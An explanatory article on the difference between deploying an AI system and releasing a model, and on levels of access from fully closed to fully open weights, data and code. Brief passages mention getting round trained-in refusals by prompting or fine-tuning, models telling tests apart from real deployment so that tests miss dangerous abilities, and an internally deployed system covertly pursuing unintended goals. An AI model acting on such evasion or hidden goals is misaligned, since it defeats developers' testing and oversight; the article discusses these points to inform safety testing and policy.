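# AI deployment and model release: how to tell them apart, and the range from closed to fully open models

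## Models, systems and weights

AI deployment is putting a finished AI system into use, and model release is making a trained model's weights, code or data available to other people. OpenAI did both in one week of August 2025. On the Tuesday it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as files anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller model takes up 12.8 GiB and can run on a computer with 16 GB of memory, even offline. On the Thursday OpenAI deployed GPT-5 in ChatGPT. People could use GPT-5 through a website, but its weights, the numbers used to compute its answers, stayed on servers under OpenAI's control.

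Deployment and model release are easy to confuse because companies announce both as releasing a model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) both carry the "Release" tag. In the second, OpenAI writes that it is "releasing GPT‑5 pro", although nobody outside the company could download that model's weights.

### How a model becomes a file

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of small connected calculating units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's result counts in the next. The network's architecture is its layout, meaning how many layers it has, what connects to what, and the order of operations. Fortune (2025), reporting on gpt-oss, explained weights as the numbers "often described as the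 model's brains". That description conveys their importance, but a file of weights does nothing until other software uses it in calculations.

Developers set a model's weights through training rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers first gather text, images or other data, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. Pre-training comes next. For a language model, the training code has the network predict the next word or word-piece of a passage, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For gpt-oss, it repeated this across trillions of word-pieces. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or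 months. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on a single chip.

The initial training produces a base model, which can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, using examples of good answers or a scoring method that rewards better ones. It changes the weights and therefore the behaviour. Other people can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning produces either a complete new set of weights or a much smaller file, called an adapter, which the software applies on top of the old weights.

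| Step | What developers do | Files they have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gather, clean and label examples | The dataset and the code that cleaned it |
| Pre-training | Run the dataset through the network and adjust the weights | Training code and the base model's weights |
| Fine-tuning | Train further on chosen examples or rewards | Fine-tuning data and code; new weights or an adapter |
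| Preparing to run the model | Write software that applies the weights to new inputs | Inference code |
| System integration | Join the model to an interface, filters and tools | Application code, settings and standing instructions |

A developer can publish any of these files or none. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from Switzerland, describes a release that is close to fully open. Anyone can download the weights, the training code and the evaluation code, and the report identifies every dataset and the version the team used. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers far more often publish the weights but withhold the training code and the data.

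### What it takes to run a model

Running a model requires more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists four requirements: the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary to split text into numbered pieces, called tokens. The vocabulary for gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens.

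Inference is the use of a trained model to produce outputs, and inference code is the software that does it. For a language model, the code loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into tokens, and passes them through the layers to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Inference leaves the weights unchanged. Training code also measures errors and adjusts the weights, but users don't need it to run the model. Meta, for example, supplies inference code with its Llama models but no training code. Someone who downloads Llama can run it, and can fine-tune it with other people's software, but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

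Whether a computer can run a model usually depends on its memory. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion weights, which would take up about 39 GiB at sixteen bits each, a common precision. OpenAI shrank the file to 12.8 GiB by rounding most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, which is called quantization. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights and takes up 60.8 GiB. It fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, but that is data-centre hardware that most people don't have at home.

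*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) relied on both ways of using a model to test how well language models spot bugs introduced when programmers reorganise code. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b on a Mac Mini with 64 GB of memory, using Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. They had no file to run for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, so they sent their questions to OpenAI through its API, which required only a key, a password-like code that identifies the customer.

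An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another, regardless of who owns the machine that receives them. The researchers' script also reached gpt-oss-20b by sending requests to an address, but that address led to Ollama on their own computer. In discussions of AI policy, "API access" nearly always means that someone else keeps and runs the weights. People disagree about whether that amounts to releasing the model.

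### From model to system

Few people use a model on its own. Before a model reaches the public, developers combine it with other software to make an AI system, a step they call system integration. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

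This helps explain the idea, but GPT-5 is more complicated. OpenAI introduced it as "a unified system" made up of a fast model for most questions, a slower one for hard problems, and a router that sends each question to one or the other. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. So by OpenAI's own description, what Bengio and colleagues call the model was already a system before anyone built ChatGPT around it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI's presentation "deliberately makes the definition of model unclear". The definition is unclear, but it is harder to show that this was deliberate, since OpenAI may simply have wanted one product name for several parts.

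Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that most regulatory definitions derive from a few OECD texts that don't clearly distinguish models from systems. They propose stricter definitions. A model consists of its trained parameters (the weights and any other numbers set by training) and the architecture needed to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from the world and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these parts.

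The weights are part of the model. So is a fine-tuning adapter, because it consists of trained numbers and is useless on its own. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model before each conversation, is part of the system, however much it changes the answers. So is a database that the software searches for facts while answering.

Under this test, a router can be part of a single model or part of a system of several models. Each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers contains 32 sub-networks, or "experts", and a small trained router picks four of them for every token. Sun and colleagues would count gpt-oss-20b as one model, since the experts work together on each output and nobody designed them to run separately. GPT-5's router, as OpenAI described it in August 2025, picks between models that can each answer a question on their own, so by the same reasoning GPT-5 is a system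 of several models.

The test is hard to apply to filters because many of them are small neural networks with their own trained parameters. Sun and colleagues at one point allow that such a filter may be part of the model, but later class output filters as parts of the system. Their rule about parts that cannot work alone suggests that a filter that can classify a text by itself is a second model inside the same system.

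Developers' documentation has changed along with their products. OpenAI published a "model card", a document on a model's purpose, performance and limits, for GPT-3, and switched to "system card" from GPT-4 on. Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro even though the document covers product-level safety filtering, so a document's title is weak evidence of what it covers.

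Courts have also had to distinguish between models and systems. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers of the system rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had led the model to produce the material.

### What a licence does

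The licence for a model's weights is a legal text in which the owner gives others permission to use them and sets the conditions. Both gpt-oss models come under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004 that lets people use, change and redistribute a work, commercially or otherwise, under light conditions. Customers of ChatGPT or OpenAI's API get no copy of the weights, so terms of service govern how they use the models instead.

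A licence has legal force but no technical force, so the weights run just as well for someone who breaks its terms. Developers sometimes add a separate policy on acceptable use, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The Apertus team put its models behind a gated download that records each user's agreement to such a policy. The gate does not control what users do with a copy after they download it.

Apache 2.0 also predates the AI models that developers now release under it. The licence covers a "Work", and its drafters had software in mind. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a revised text that would replace "Work" with "Model" and name the model's parts as the trained weights and the code that enables inference, training and fine-tuning. Until licences name these parts, readers have to check which of a developer's files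 a licence covers.

### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Developers try to stop their models from helping with, say, the making of a biological weapon, and they can do it in two places.

Some safeguards are built in through training. Bengio and colleagues describe these as "baked into the model parameters". For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data, so that the weights would hold less of it, and then fine-tuned the models to refuse a range of harmful requests. Both measures exist only as slight differences in the values of billions of weights, so there is no separate part to switch off, and anyone who copies the weights file copies the safeguards too.

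Safeguards can also be built into the system around the model. An input filter checks a request before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A monitor can read the intermediate reasoning that some models write out, and the company can close the account of a customer who keeps making harmful requests. GPT-5 in ChatGPT had safeguards in both the model and the system. OpenAI trained the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, and for biological risks it added "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors" and enforcement procedures.

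Users can get round trained-in refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them by fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but filters use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Developers who run their own service therefore tend to use both, hoping that one will catch what the other misses.

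A person who downloads gpt-oss gets only the first kind. OpenAI tells developers and businesses that in some settings they will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its API and products. It called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

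## How to tell a deployment from a release

OpenAI released two models when it published the gpt-oss weights. A hospital that builds a chatbot on one of them deploys a system. Different people can carry out the release and the deployment, months apart, and either can happen without the other. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls them "distinct activities that are easily confused". Specialists mostly agree on what deployment is but disagree about release, particularly about whether a company releases a model when it gives customers access through an API.

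### Where the definitions differ

In the 2025 report, deployment means putting an integrated AI system into use. Release means making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or integrate into their own systems. ChatGPT is an example of deployment because its users get answers from the system rather than a model they can build with.

An API customer can do much of this building too, which makes the distinction harder to draw. The customer can use the model, integrate it into an app, and study it to some extent by sending it questions. Bengio describes such integrations as a form of deployment, although they also fit his definition of release. He places GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI kept private, towards the closed end of a "spectrum of model release options". At the very end are models that a company keeps for internal research and development, although it is odd to call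 this a release option when nobody outside the company receives anything.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define model release as making the base model accessible to others. A release can be open-weight, where people can download the parameters, or closed-weight, which they describe as "API access only". But just before this, they list APIs and online user interfaces among the ways companies deploy systems. By their definitions, a company that opens an API is both deploying a system and releasing a model, which may be what they intended.

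Their phrase "base model" is also imprecise. Elsewhere in the same table it means the product of pre-training, before any fine-tuning. In that sense, publishing gpt-oss would not count as a release, because OpenAI fine-tuned the models first. Here they presumably mean the model a product is built on, whatever training it has had.

Bengio and colleagues improve the definition of deployment by using the phrase "for its intended use", which covers a company's staff as well as its customers. A summary table in the 2025 edition describes developers making a system available "for others to use", which leaves out a company that uses its own system, although the main text mentions that case.

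Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish release from deployment differently in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. To analyze copyright, they divide the making of generative AI into a supply chain of eight stages, from writing books and painting pictures to adjusting a finished model. At the sixth stage, a developer can release a model by uploading its parameters for others to download, or deploy it by embedding it in a larger software system that people use as a service. They classify public APIs, such as those for OpenAI's GPT models, as deployment.

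Lee and colleagues draw the line there because, they argue, the law may have to treat a company that runs a service differently from a developer that publishes weights. The company can filter what users ask for and what the model produces, so a court may hold it partly responsible when the service copies someone's work. A developer that publishes weights can't do this. It may have trained the model not to reproduce copyrighted material, but someone else can undo that training by fine-tuning the model.

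Even so, a page after defining release as an upload, the paper describes a model "released as a hosted service". Company announcements are unlikely to use the term more consistently than a paper that defines it.

### Three meanings of "release"

These texts and the announcements around them use the word in three ways.

In its narrow meaning, a release happens only when a developer gives others the model's files. The argument for this meaning is that sharing the files changes so much. NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, examined models with widely available weights and described three consequences. People can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. The developer can no longer see or moderate what they do with it. They can also run it on computers they own or rent without sharing their data with the developer, which matters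 to hospitals and banks. An API offers at most a limited version of the first. The drawback of the narrow meaning is that a company can offer a powerful model to any programmer through an API and still truthfully say that it has not released it.

The broad meaning covers any outside access to the model, with or without files. This is useful because many benefits and harms begin as soon as outsiders can send requests. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need the weights if the API provides it. Outside developers can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The drawback is that the broad meaning puts GPT-4o and Llama under one word, so a writer then needs "open-weight"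 and "closed-weight" to distinguish them.

In everyday use, a release is any launch, which is good enough for dates. Bengio charts the test scores of leading models by "release date", with an exception for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet launched. The chart is meant to show how fast models are improving, so it doesn't matter whether a given model arrived as a download or on a website. The everyday meaning isn't enough for a reader who wants to know what people outside the company can do with the model.

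The narrow meaning of "release" works best for classifying an event, provided that the writer mentions API access separately. An outsider can usually check whether it applies by seeing if there is a file to download.

### Two questions and four answers

It is possible to classify most events without settling the argument about words, by asking two questions:

- Is an integrated system in use?
- Has anyone outside the developer obtained a copy of the weights, code or data?

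An AI system has been deployed if it is in use, and its model has been released if the developer has given out a copy. Either can happen without the other, so a model may be deployed, released, both or neither.

| | Nobody outside has a copy | Someone outside has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **No system in use** | Neither: OpenAI's experimental mathematics model during its 2025 olympiad test | Release only: Mixtral 8x7B as Mistral first posted it |
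| **A system in use** | Deployment only: GPT-5 in ChatGPT | Both: Stable Diffusion, with the DreamStudio website |

A model that has only been tested is neither deployed nor released. In 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, in what Bengio and colleagues describe as a structured test. Developers constantly run their models to test them, but this is preparation for the intended use and doesn't count as deployment. If OpenAI's staff had also relied on the model for their daily work, that would have been a deployment, and people outside the company would have had little chance of finding out.

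A hosted chatbot, such as GPT-5 in ChatGPT, is a clear case of deployment. So is Midjourney, an image generator whose users message an automated account on Discord, a messaging service, and get pictures back. The ChatGPT phone app is also a deployment, even though users download it, because the app is only an interface to a model that runs remotely.

Some apps run a small model on the phone. Their users hold a copy of the weights, though it may be encrypted and they may have no permission to study or change it. Lee and colleagues place closed-source apps between hosted services and open-source software. That seems right, because the developer has distributed the weights but hasn't offered them for others to build on.

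**Weights with no service.** In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI posted the weights of Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls distribution. The posting included no website, chat window or filter, so it was a release but not a deployment. The first person to load the files into a working program made a deployment, even if they were the only user. Lee and colleagues count even a program like Ollama as a deployment option.

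A company can both release a model and deploy a system that contains it. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from descriptions, by letting people download it. It also deployed DreamStudio, a website built on its own services, where people can use the model without installing anything. Lee and colleagues warn that the deployed and downloadable versions of a model may differ, and that a company may not tell its users. Testing the website therefore does not necessarily test the weights people download.

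Giving the weights to a limited group is still a release, which is why the question about copies says "anyone". Meta, for example, at first gave Llama's weights only to people who asked for them. Copies soon appeared on 4chan. A leak like this also gives outsiders the weights and may have much the same effects as a release, but the developer didn't choose it.

Saying which files people have received also helps. Researchers can use a published dataset to study what a model learned from, but not to run the model. Publishing the data alone would not count as a model release under the definition that Lee and colleagues use.

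### API access

An API customer does not receive a copy of the model. It is less clear whether an integrated system is in use, because the company may supply no chat window or standing instructions. The customer then does most of the integration by building the interface, writing the instructions and adding any tools. This is the best argument for the broad meaning of release, because the customer is buying nearly the bare model.

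API access is close to a release, but the provider's software still passes each request to the model and returns the answer, and it can filter both. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, a model joined to a working interface is already a system, so API access on its own is a deployment. The app that a customer builds on top is another deployment.

Fine-tuning through an API is the hardest case for this classification. In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own examples. Customers who do this change the model, which is one of the things a release is supposed to allow, and NTIA notes that people can use fine-tuning to get around some safeguards in closed models. But the changed weights stay with OpenAI. The customer can't copy them, pass them on or keep using them if OpenAI closes the account.

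Whether to group API access with release or with chatbots depends on the purpose of the comparison. API access is close to release in a study of who can build products with a model or who might misuse it, since it reaches many of the same people. If the study is about who can stop misuse that has already begun, API access belongs with chatbots. A writer can be clear to both audiences by saying that the model is available through an API and that its weights are not.

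### When someone else runs the service

Bengio gives the example of a company that designs a customer service chatbot powered by another company's AI. It can build the chatbot in two ways, and customers see the same chat window in both. If the chatbot company sends customers' questions to the AI developer's API, both companies have deployed a system and neither has released a model. If it downloads open weights and runs them on its own servers, the developer has released the model and the chatbot company has deployed it.

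An answer to whether a model has been released or deployed should say by whom and when. Eleven companies may have deployed a model that its developer has not. A model that was released but not yet deployed on Monday may be part of someone else's product by Friday, without any further action by the developer. Whoever runs the weights then has to turn them into a service.

A developer that rents servers from a cloud company has to put its model's weights on that company's machines, so an outsider physically holds a copy. This is not a release if the contract lets the cloud company store and run the weights only on the developer's behalf. The cloud company then has no permission to study the model, change it or build on it, and those are the permissions that define a release.

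NTIA notes that a model can also be open at one stage and closed at another, as when a company customises an open base model for a closed consumer system. Suppose an insurer downloads Llama, fine-tunes it on old claims and offers the result through a website. Meta has released the base model, but the insurer has only deployed a system, because nobody outside the company has the fine-tuned weights. This is true even if the insurer's advertising describes the product as using open AI. Customers can download the original Llama, but they can't inspect the insurer's changes.

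LMSYS Org, a research group, started from the same family of models but published the weights of its version. It fine-tuned Llama on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT and called the result Vicuna. Llama and Vicuna are therefore different models, released separately by different organisations. Others could then build their own models from Vicuna. Lee and colleagues point out that "base" and "fine-tuned" describe only how one model relates to another, so it is safer to name the exact version than to call a whole family open or closed.

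### Use inside the developer's own company

In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers, which it attributes to an internal model, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. OpenAI has not named the model, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Anyone can read the papers and run the proof, but the public cannot download the model.

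The Lean proof that OpenAI published is code, but it is an output of the model, just as a budget is an output of a spreadsheet program. Only code that trains or runs the model counts towards a model release, however remarkable the model's outputs are.

It is harder to decide whether the model was in use or only under test, but internal deployment is the better description, even if the same runs also showed OpenAI how good the model was. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions the need to "evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences", which, taken alone, would put the work in the same class as the olympiad test. But nobody needs new theorems from an olympiad, where the answers are known beforehand, whereas OpenAI expected other people to build on this research. When it put an earlier batch of results in the same public repository in October, it set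 up procedures for revising and citing the papers and promised to fund workshops on major results produced by AI.

The announcement also uses "release" in its everyday sense. OpenAI wrote that it was "releasing" the results and, a few paragraphs later, that it was working to "responsibly release the model" that produced them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, combined both uses in a headline about 722 papers from a model that OpenAI had not released. A reader could easily take "not released" to mean that the model was not being used.

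In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and they expect the most advanced future systems to be used inside those companies first. They found that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

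The concept matters because outsiders have little information about internal deployment. When a company launches a product, customers and journalists can try it, and the company often responds to the problems they find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment generates no comparable signals, although a company may configure its internal systems differently, give them privileged access and put them to high-stakes uses. The mathematics papers are a partial exception, since they revealed that a model was in use. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and the theorems don't show whether the same model also writes the company's software.

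The term "internal" can also mislead. A deployment is internal when only the developer's own people use the system. Lee and colleagues give a Google language model built into Google Search as an example of internal use. Google keeps the weights and runs the model, but the public uses the search engine, so this is an external deployment by Stix and colleagues' definition.

### What goes wrong when people mix the words

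Bengio and colleagues report that several companies chose in 2025 to "release new models" with additional safeguards, after "pre-deployment testing" could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Mixing the two terms is harmless for a hosted model. The company launches the service and gives outsiders access on the same day, so testing before deployment is also testing before release.

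Suppose a developer promises to test a model before deployment, but plans only to post the weights and not to run a service of its own. Taken literally, the promise requires no testing, because the developer will never deploy the model, and the people who do will have made no such promise.

The developer may instead mean that it will test the model before posting it, but what it will test is still unclear. If it tests the model inside an app that filters inputs and outputs, a good result would apply to a system that no downloader receives. Testing the weights without filters is better, but a hostile user's fine-tuning may remove the refusals seen in the test, and that user can then, as NTIA notes, pass the altered model on. A test meant to cover this risk has to include an attempt to remove the refusals through fine-tuning.

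Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real-world deployment, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. The developer of a hosted product can at least make the test resemble the system it is about to launch. This is harder with posted weights, because they will go into many systems that do not exist yet.

The timing of tests also matters more for a release than for a deployment, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A meaningful promise would therefore be to test the weights before release, first without filters and again after fine-tuning intended to remove refusals.

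Internal deployment can cause the same confusion in reverse. A company can honestly promise "pre-release testing" even if the tests come months after it deployed the model to its own staff. That order is reasonable if the danger lies in what outsiders might do with the model. But one danger Stix and colleagues consider is that an advanced system inside a company might covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. Tests for this have to come before staff start using the system, and a promise of pre-release testing does not require that.

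## The levels of access, from fully closed to fully open

Outsiders can do more with some deployed or released models than with others. Someone with the weights on her own server can examine the model's internals, but someone using a chat window cannot. Researchers therefore rank levels of access on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

### Where the scale comes from

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines generative systems that developers publicly disclosed between 2018 and 2022 and describes six levels of access. It argues that greater openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for developers to control its risks.

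*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) adapted this scale for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and numbered its levels from 0 to 6. The seven levels in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report are the most useful of the three sets because they separate several things that Solaiman groups together.

| Solaiman | Brammer | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Fully closed; paper publication | Fully closed |
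| Gradual or staged | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Hosted | Query API | Hosted |
| Cloud-based or API | Query API; modular API | API access to the model; API access to fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | Gated download; non-gated download | Weights available for download |
| Fully open | Fully open | Weights, data and code with use restrictions; the same without restrictions |

The scales can put the same model on different levels. BLOOM is a multilingual language model from the BigScience research community. Solaiman and Brammer call it fully open because BigScience published all its components. Bengio and colleagues put it one level lower because its licence restricts how people may use it. Lambert (2026) still lists it as fully open in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. The stricter test is more helpful to people choosing a model, because they need to know whether they may use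 the files as well as whether they can get them.

### Why "staged" is not a level

Solaiman's "gradual or staged" level doesn't fit with the others because it describes when the developer plans to allow more access, while the other levels describe what an outsider can do.

Staged releases can start at different levels of access. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Anyone could download a smaller version within the first week, while the largest stayed with OpenAI and its research partners for most of the nine months. In 2022 Stability AI first offered a hosted version of Stable Diffusion, which people could only send prompts to, and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

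Solaiman classified systems by how their developers first released them, and she notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today. But people could download the small version in its first week. Brammer leaves the timing of releases out of her scale, and Bengio and colleagues mention staged release only as a way to give access to progressively larger groups.

The release schedule is still worth recording beside the access level, as in "hosted now, weights planned for June". People then know whether to expect more access, and researchers have a date to plan around.

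### Fully closed

Outsiders cannot send requests to a fully closed model. They know only what its developer tells them, and may not know that it exists. When Solaiman wrote, Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were both fully closed. People could read about them and look at sample outputs chosen by the developers. Solaiman warns that developers may choose only images of animals or human silhouettes. People can't tell from such images whether a model tends to draw doctors as men.

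Brammer gives published papers a level of their own. A detailed paper can help other developers rebuild a model, and she thinks it most helps those skilled enough to follow the method but not to discover it themselves. This is a good reason to think carefully about what a paper contains, but its readers still can't use the model, so it makes more sense to describe the model as fully closed and mention the paper separately.

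Bengio and colleagues define a fully closed model as one that users cannot "directly interact" with. Such a model can still affect people outside the company. For example, a bank's fraud-detection model might block a customer's card even though the customer can't query it. Outside researchers can study only the model's effects and whatever outputs the developer publishes. That can be enough to check a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on the model, but not to measure how often the model makes mistakes.

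### Hosted access

With hosted access, people use a model through an application that someone else runs. They can enter a prompt, look at the result and try again. They usually can't see the system prompt or the filters, and may not know which of the company's models answered. They also can't build the model into their own products. A researcher can test a few hundred prompts by hand, but testing tens of thousands would be impractical.

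Some research needs hosted access even when more open access is available. A study of the answers teenagers get when they ask a chatbot about dieting has to use the chatbot itself, because the same model may answer differently through an API, without the app's instructions and filters.

Companies often start by offering a model only through their own products and add an API later. OpenAI added one seven months after it launched the image generator DALL·E 2. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered API access only to selected partners, as a "private preview", so everyone else had to use Meta's own products. Fortune (2026) called this "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

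### API access

Most businesses that want to build a product on someone else's model need at least API access, and so do researchers who want to run large sets of test questions. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra through its API and in its own products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The provider keeps the weights, the training data and the model's internal calculations hidden, although customers can sometimes work out more than they have been told. For example, Solaiman says that testing software from EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, helped people work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

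API research also depends on the provider keeping the model available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster, but it may give only two weeks' notice for preview models. It will shut down GPT-5 in the API on 11 December 2026. Researchers who tested GPT-5 through the standard API will then be unable to repeat their experiments unless OpenAI sells them continued access, which it sometimes does for customers who need it.

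Brammer describes a deeper kind of API access, which she calls modular access and others call research access. It gives users information about a model's training or access to some of its components, but the developer keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't let users modify it. This would suit a researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer, which is hard for an ordinary customer to find out.

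### Fine-tuning through an API

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how this kind of access works for some Gemini models. The customer prepares a dataset of examples and starts a training job from a web page or their own code. Google runs the training, and the customer can then send requests to the changed model.

A company might want to fine-tune a model hosted by its provider if it has to sort insurance claims into 200 categories of its own and written instructions don't produce consistent results. Researchers can use the same access to test whether a small amount of further training weakens a model's refusals. But the provider receives their training examples and can reject the job, so they can run only the experiments that the provider is willing to host.

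Bengio and colleagues' example of this level, GPT-5, is already out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its platform. In July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. They can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

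GPT-6.2 Astra does not support fine-tuning, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, so customers can customize OpenAI's strongest public model less than they once could some of its weaker ones. Google still offered fine-tuning in June, when StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash among the supported models. Despite the headline, the Pro model on the list was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

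### Downloadable weights

People who download the weights can run and fine-tune the model themselves, keep the same version for as long as they like, and examine its calculations while it produces an answer. Much interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, needs at least this level of access, as do products that must work offline. Bengio and colleagues also mention adapting models to minority languages that developers have neglected.

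Developers usually keep the training data private, so when a model does well on a published exam, users can't check whether the exam was in the data or tell how much of the score comes from memorization.

Product announcements can obscure this limit. Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model as "fully open-weights", which is easily mistaken for "fully open". Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download the weights. Brammer makes a similar mistake when she gives Mistral 7B as an example of a fully open model, even though Mistral did not publish its training data.

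Nvidia's Nemotron models are harder to classify. Lambert says Nvidia publishes a good amount of the data behind them, but not all of it. They are more open than Ergo but still belong at this level, because a researcher may need to check the missing data.

Developers now open much larger models than they did when Solaiman drew up her scale. She found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally towards the open end, while more powerful ones tended to be closed. Amazon's open-weights model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026).

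How much performance people give up by choosing open weights depends on the test. Amazon reports that on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 77.9. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than both, at 71.3. But on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Ergo 65.4. The second result is probably a better guide to everyday work, since Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data and had no obvious reason to favour a competitor.

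People who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model can often use it through someone else's API. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven API platforms that offered the model on the day Meta released its weights. Customers of those platforms have only API access, but if one platform closes, they can move to another or download the weights.

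### Weights, data and code

If the developer also releases the training data and code, outsiders can study how the model came to behave as it does. They can search the data for a passage that the model reproduces, or remove one source, retrain the model and see what changes. Retraining may cost more than a university can afford, but searching the data is much cheaper.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish releases that restrict use from those that do not. The restrictions make little difference to what people can technically do. They matter most to businesses, which have to check whether the licence permits their planned product.

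BLOOM is the older example of a release with restrictions. Apertus 1.5, the Swiss model family, probably belongs here too, because its developers ask people to accept a use policy before downloading the weights. That acceptance step is also a gate, so Solaiman would hesitate to call Apertus fully open, since her definition of a fully open system doesn't allow gates.

A fully open release removes the restrictions on use. Lambert's examples include Pythia, a set of models of different sizes for studying how behaviour changes with scale, and Olmo 3, a reasoning model from the research institute Ai2. Lambert helped build the Olmo family, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance. Researchers need this level, or the one below it, to reproduce a model from scratch. A company that wants to reuse every part for any purpose needs full openness.

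Even fully open releases vary in how much documentation they include. Solaiman asks only for basic documentation, so one team may explain why it chose each dataset while another just provides the files.

### Vetted access

The levels describe what people can do with a model, but a developer can also vet users to limit who gets access. Solaiman treats vetting as a separate choice that a developer can apply to hosted access, an API or downloadable files. Brammer separates gated from non-gated downloads but doesn't do the same for services, although a company can vet the users of a service too.

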